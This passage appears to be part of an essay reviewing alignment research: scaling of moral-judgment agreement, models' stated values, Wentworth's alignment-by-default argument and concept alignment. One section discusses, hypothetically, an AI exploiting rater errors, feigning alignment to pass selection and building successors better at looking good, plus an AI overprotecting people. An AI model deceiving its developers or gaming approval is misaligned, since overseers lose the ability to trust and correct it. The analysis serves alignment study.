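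Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. He gave up to 10,000 dilemmas to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 and 1,000 billion parameters (for proprietary models, he relied on published estimates). For each of nine factors, such as age, species and the number of lives at stake, he measured how much it affected the model's choices. The distance $D$ between a model's nine numbers and people's fell with the model's size $S$:

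$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people, since $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation. Models that reasoned at length before answering also matched people better, especially among smaller models.

A model can match people more closely without making better moral judgments. Two of the nine factors are social status and physical fitness. If people tend to spare higher-status and fitter people, a model has to do the same to get a perfect score. The human data also came mostly from Western countries, so a model that moves closer to the average could move further from the values of people elsewhere.

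Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, found no such steady improvement. They asked 75 language models and 376 people in the United States how important six qualities are for an AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. "Agency" here means that an AI chooses its own goals. These are the average ratings:

| Quality | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 9.81 | 6.93 |
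| Social good | 9.74 | 7.25 |
| Performance | 9.24 | 6.73 |
| Adaptive capacity | 9.04 | 7.46 |
| Relational integration | 8.83 | 6.88 |
| Agency | 1.79 | 3.55 |

Lau and colleagues subtracted each profile's own average, then scored each model by

$$\text{fidelity} = r \times \frac{1}{1 + \text{RMSE}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation with the average human profile and RMSE is the typical size of the differences from it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the highest score (0.575), while GPT-5 scored 0.296. The larger models generally had the same broad profile as people but exaggerated it. Even the lowest-scoring quarter of models had an average correlation of 0.933, so their low scores came mainly from the size of the differences.

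That correlation is less impressive than it looks because it depends almost entirely on agency. Without agency, the correlation between models and people across the other five averages in the table is only about 0.04. People rated adaptive capacity highest, while it came fourth in the models' ratings. The clear point of agreement is that an AI shouldn't set its own goals, and the models' ratings reflect this more strongly than people's.

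The finding about size is also less precise than Takemoto's, because Lau and colleagues mostly grouped models by labels such as "mini" or "pro" instead of relating the scores to parameter counts. People answered as users of AI and models answered as AIs, which may explain some of the differences. The questions were about what makes a good AI, which is only a small part of what people value.

Neither study isolates what a model learns from prediction alone, since developers had already trained most of these models to follow instructions. The best defence of premise 1 is that a model may represent values better than it reports them. Small Qwen models, for instance, represented words in a human-like way even when their answers were no better than guesses. A system that predicts human writing also has to predict what people will praise, resent and forgive. So models probably contain a lot of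 information about values, but they may not store it in the simple form that Wentworth's argument requires.

### Does training select what is good or what raters approve?

Developers can't train a system on human values directly, so they train it on data about what people want, such as raters' judgments of its answers. Those judgments are sometimes wrong. Premise 2 therefore holds only if training settles on "what is good" even though "what raters approve" fits the data at least as well.

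Wentworth suggests that noisy data could help. Suppose raters approve good answers, but about one answer in 100 is a bad one that they approve because it sounds confident. In 100 examples, the one or so exception looks like noise. A system that already represents goodness can score well by using that representation, and learning about the raters would improve its score little. A million examples would include about 10,000 exceptions, all with the same cause, so a system that learns to predict approval will score higher than one that relies on its representation of goodness.

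The data must therefore be good enough to point towards human values but too poor to reveal how the raters work. Wentworth says that such data may not exist. People have systematic weaknesses, so the raters' mistakes wouldn't be purely random, and more data could reveal a pattern in them.

A more basic problem is that a model trained on human writing probably already represents what various groups *say* is good, because it has to predict what they say. Those concepts fit raters' judgments more closely than actual goodness does, so training may select one of them from the start. Wentworth accepts this objection, which is why he expects alignment by default to fail most of the time, even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

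A system can also represent a concept without acting on it. In Sakata and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 14B represented which category an organism belonged to, but changing that representation rarely changed the answer. A similar gap between representing human values and acting on them could be dangerous. A system that understands what its developers want can use that understanding to look aligned, and Wentworth considers deception the main way his scenario would fail. If developers keep the systems that seem to behave well, they may select for the appearance of good behavior. Lau and colleagues cite several studies in which models' stated values differed from their choices in realistic situations, though such a difference doesn't have to involve deception.

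The best reply is that developers don't have to leave the selection to training. If a network represents human values in a simple form, researchers might find that representation and make it the system's target. They could also look for signs that a system was tracking approval instead. This would no longer be alignment by default, but it would be much easier if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. Researchers would still have to distinguish a representation of values from a representation of what people say about values, even though values and what people say about them nearly always occur together in ordinary text.

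### Pursuing a goal that is slightly wrong

Suppose that an AI's concept of welfare includes safety but leaves out the freedom that people lose when someone protects them too much. If $x$ is the amount of protection, the AI's score is $x$, while people's actual welfare is $x - x^2/20$:

| Protection | AI's score | Actual welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.00 |
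| 20 | 20 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 40 | −40.00 |

If the training examples never go above 2, the two concepts look almost the same. With the same concept, a weak system that can only reach 2 does some good, but a powerful one that can reach 40 does great harm. This is the usual objection to premise 3. Adversarial examples show that a search can find such disagreements in image classifiers, as the convergent abstraction hypothesis would lead us to expect.

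Wentworth largely avoids this problem by defining success as a "basically-correct" model of human values, but this definition makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. He also worries that errors could grow from one generation of AI to the next. A system that aims to look good, for example, would design a successor that is even better at looking good.

There is some reason to think that small errors can have small effects. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analysed a learner that hears how good or bad some acts are and uses similarity to judge new ones. In their simplest case, the learner knows the scores $y_0$ and $y_1$ of two acts and predicts the score of a third:

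$$\hat{y} = \frac{c_g\,(y_0 + y_1)}{\sigma^2 + c_p}$$

Here $c_g$ is the similarity of the new act to each known act, $c_p$ is the similarity of the known acts to each other, and $\sigma^2$ is the similarity of an act to itself. Suppose that two kinds of theft score −2 and −1, and that $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c_p = 0.5$. If people would judge a third kind of theft to have a similarity of $c_g = 0.8$ to each of the first two, the prediction should be −1.6. A learner that uses 0.7 instead predicts −1.4, and one that uses 0.2 predicts −0.4. The error grows steadily as the learner's similarities move away from people's.

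This is the best reply to the objection, but it concerns the error on a given act. A capable system searches many acts for the one with the highest predicted score, so it tends to find those it overrates most. Caution would help more, because if the AI's concept of human values included people's wish to be consulted and to correct mistakes, the AI would have a reason to stop and ask long before it reached 40. But that part of the concept would have to be accurate even where the rest was not.

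### Are shared concepts a precondition for shared values?

Wentworth argues from shared concepts towards shared values, while Rane and colleagues argue the converse, that values can't be aligned until concepts are. Besides the child and the juice, they give the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist, who mean such different things by "motion" that they would struggle to agree on which questions are worth studying.

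*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a more formal version. It studies *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an AI infers what a person wants from what they do. Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she goes to the restaurant because the only way to the bakery is through a building she wrongly thinks is locked. An AI that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

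The researchers simulated this with small mazes. In the case like Alice's, a program that inferred only preferences was confidently wrong, while one that also inferred what the person had noticed identified the right preference. The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hard case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three.

They also give a limit on how much reward the simpler method can lose:

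$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step, $\delta$ is the mismatch between how the world works and how the person thinks it works, and $\gamma$ is how much the next step counts relative to the present one. The total reward can't exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With a mismatch of 0.01, the loss could therefore reach 9% of that maximum when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and 99% when $\gamma$ is 0.99. These are worst cases, but they show how a small mismatch could matter more when a system plans further ahead.

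In Alice's case, the AI has a more accurate picture of the streets than she does, and it goes wrong by assuming that she has the same picture. It needs to know how Alice sees the situation, but it can know this without seeing it her way, as a doctor can understand a patient's mistaken beliefs without adopting them. So the case doesn't quite show that an AI must *share* her concepts.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether human-like representations help a system learn values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of acts, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and asked people to rate them on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. They also collected similarity judgments from people and took similarities from 16 embedding models and four versions of GPT. A simple learner used one model's similarities at a time. It chose among 25 acts for 1,000 rounds, receiving a noisy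 version of the human rating after each choice, and then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

Learners with more human-like similarities chose better acts and made fewer immoral choices, both during learning and on the new acts. Gradually replacing a model's similarities with human ones improved performance for every model, which is better evidence of a causal effect than the comparison between models. The exception was the difficulty scale, where human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new acts, perhaps because how difficult an act is depends on the person.

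The benefit was much weaker when nine language models played the game directly. The correlation between human-like similarities and average reward was only 0.1, probably because the models already made so few immoral choices that they had little room to improve. All the acts came from the "Justice" category of a broader dataset on ethics, and the raters were English speakers in the United States.

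### Why agreement on concepts isn't enough

In these experiments the learner's goal came from the human ratings, and the similarities only helped it predict which acts would score well. They would help just as much with the opposite goal. In the formula for the three thefts, changing the known scores from −2 and −1 to 2 and 1 changes the prediction from −1.6 to 1.6. A learner with perfectly human-like similarities would then seek out theft, and recognise new kinds of theft more reliably than a learner with less human-like similarities.

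Even among people, shared concepts don't guarantee shared values. Rane and colleagues point out that people see the world in similar ways and still disagree about values, sometimes violently. Two voters can mean the same thing by "prison" and "theft" and want thieves punished very differently.

An AI still needs to share some human concepts to pursue human values in situations its training didn't cover. A system that can't distinguish consent from silence can't reliably respect consent, however much its developers reward it for doing so. The requirement is weaker for a system with a narrow job. A program that only schedules trains can be safe and useful without any concept of human welfare, as long as people decide what it may do.
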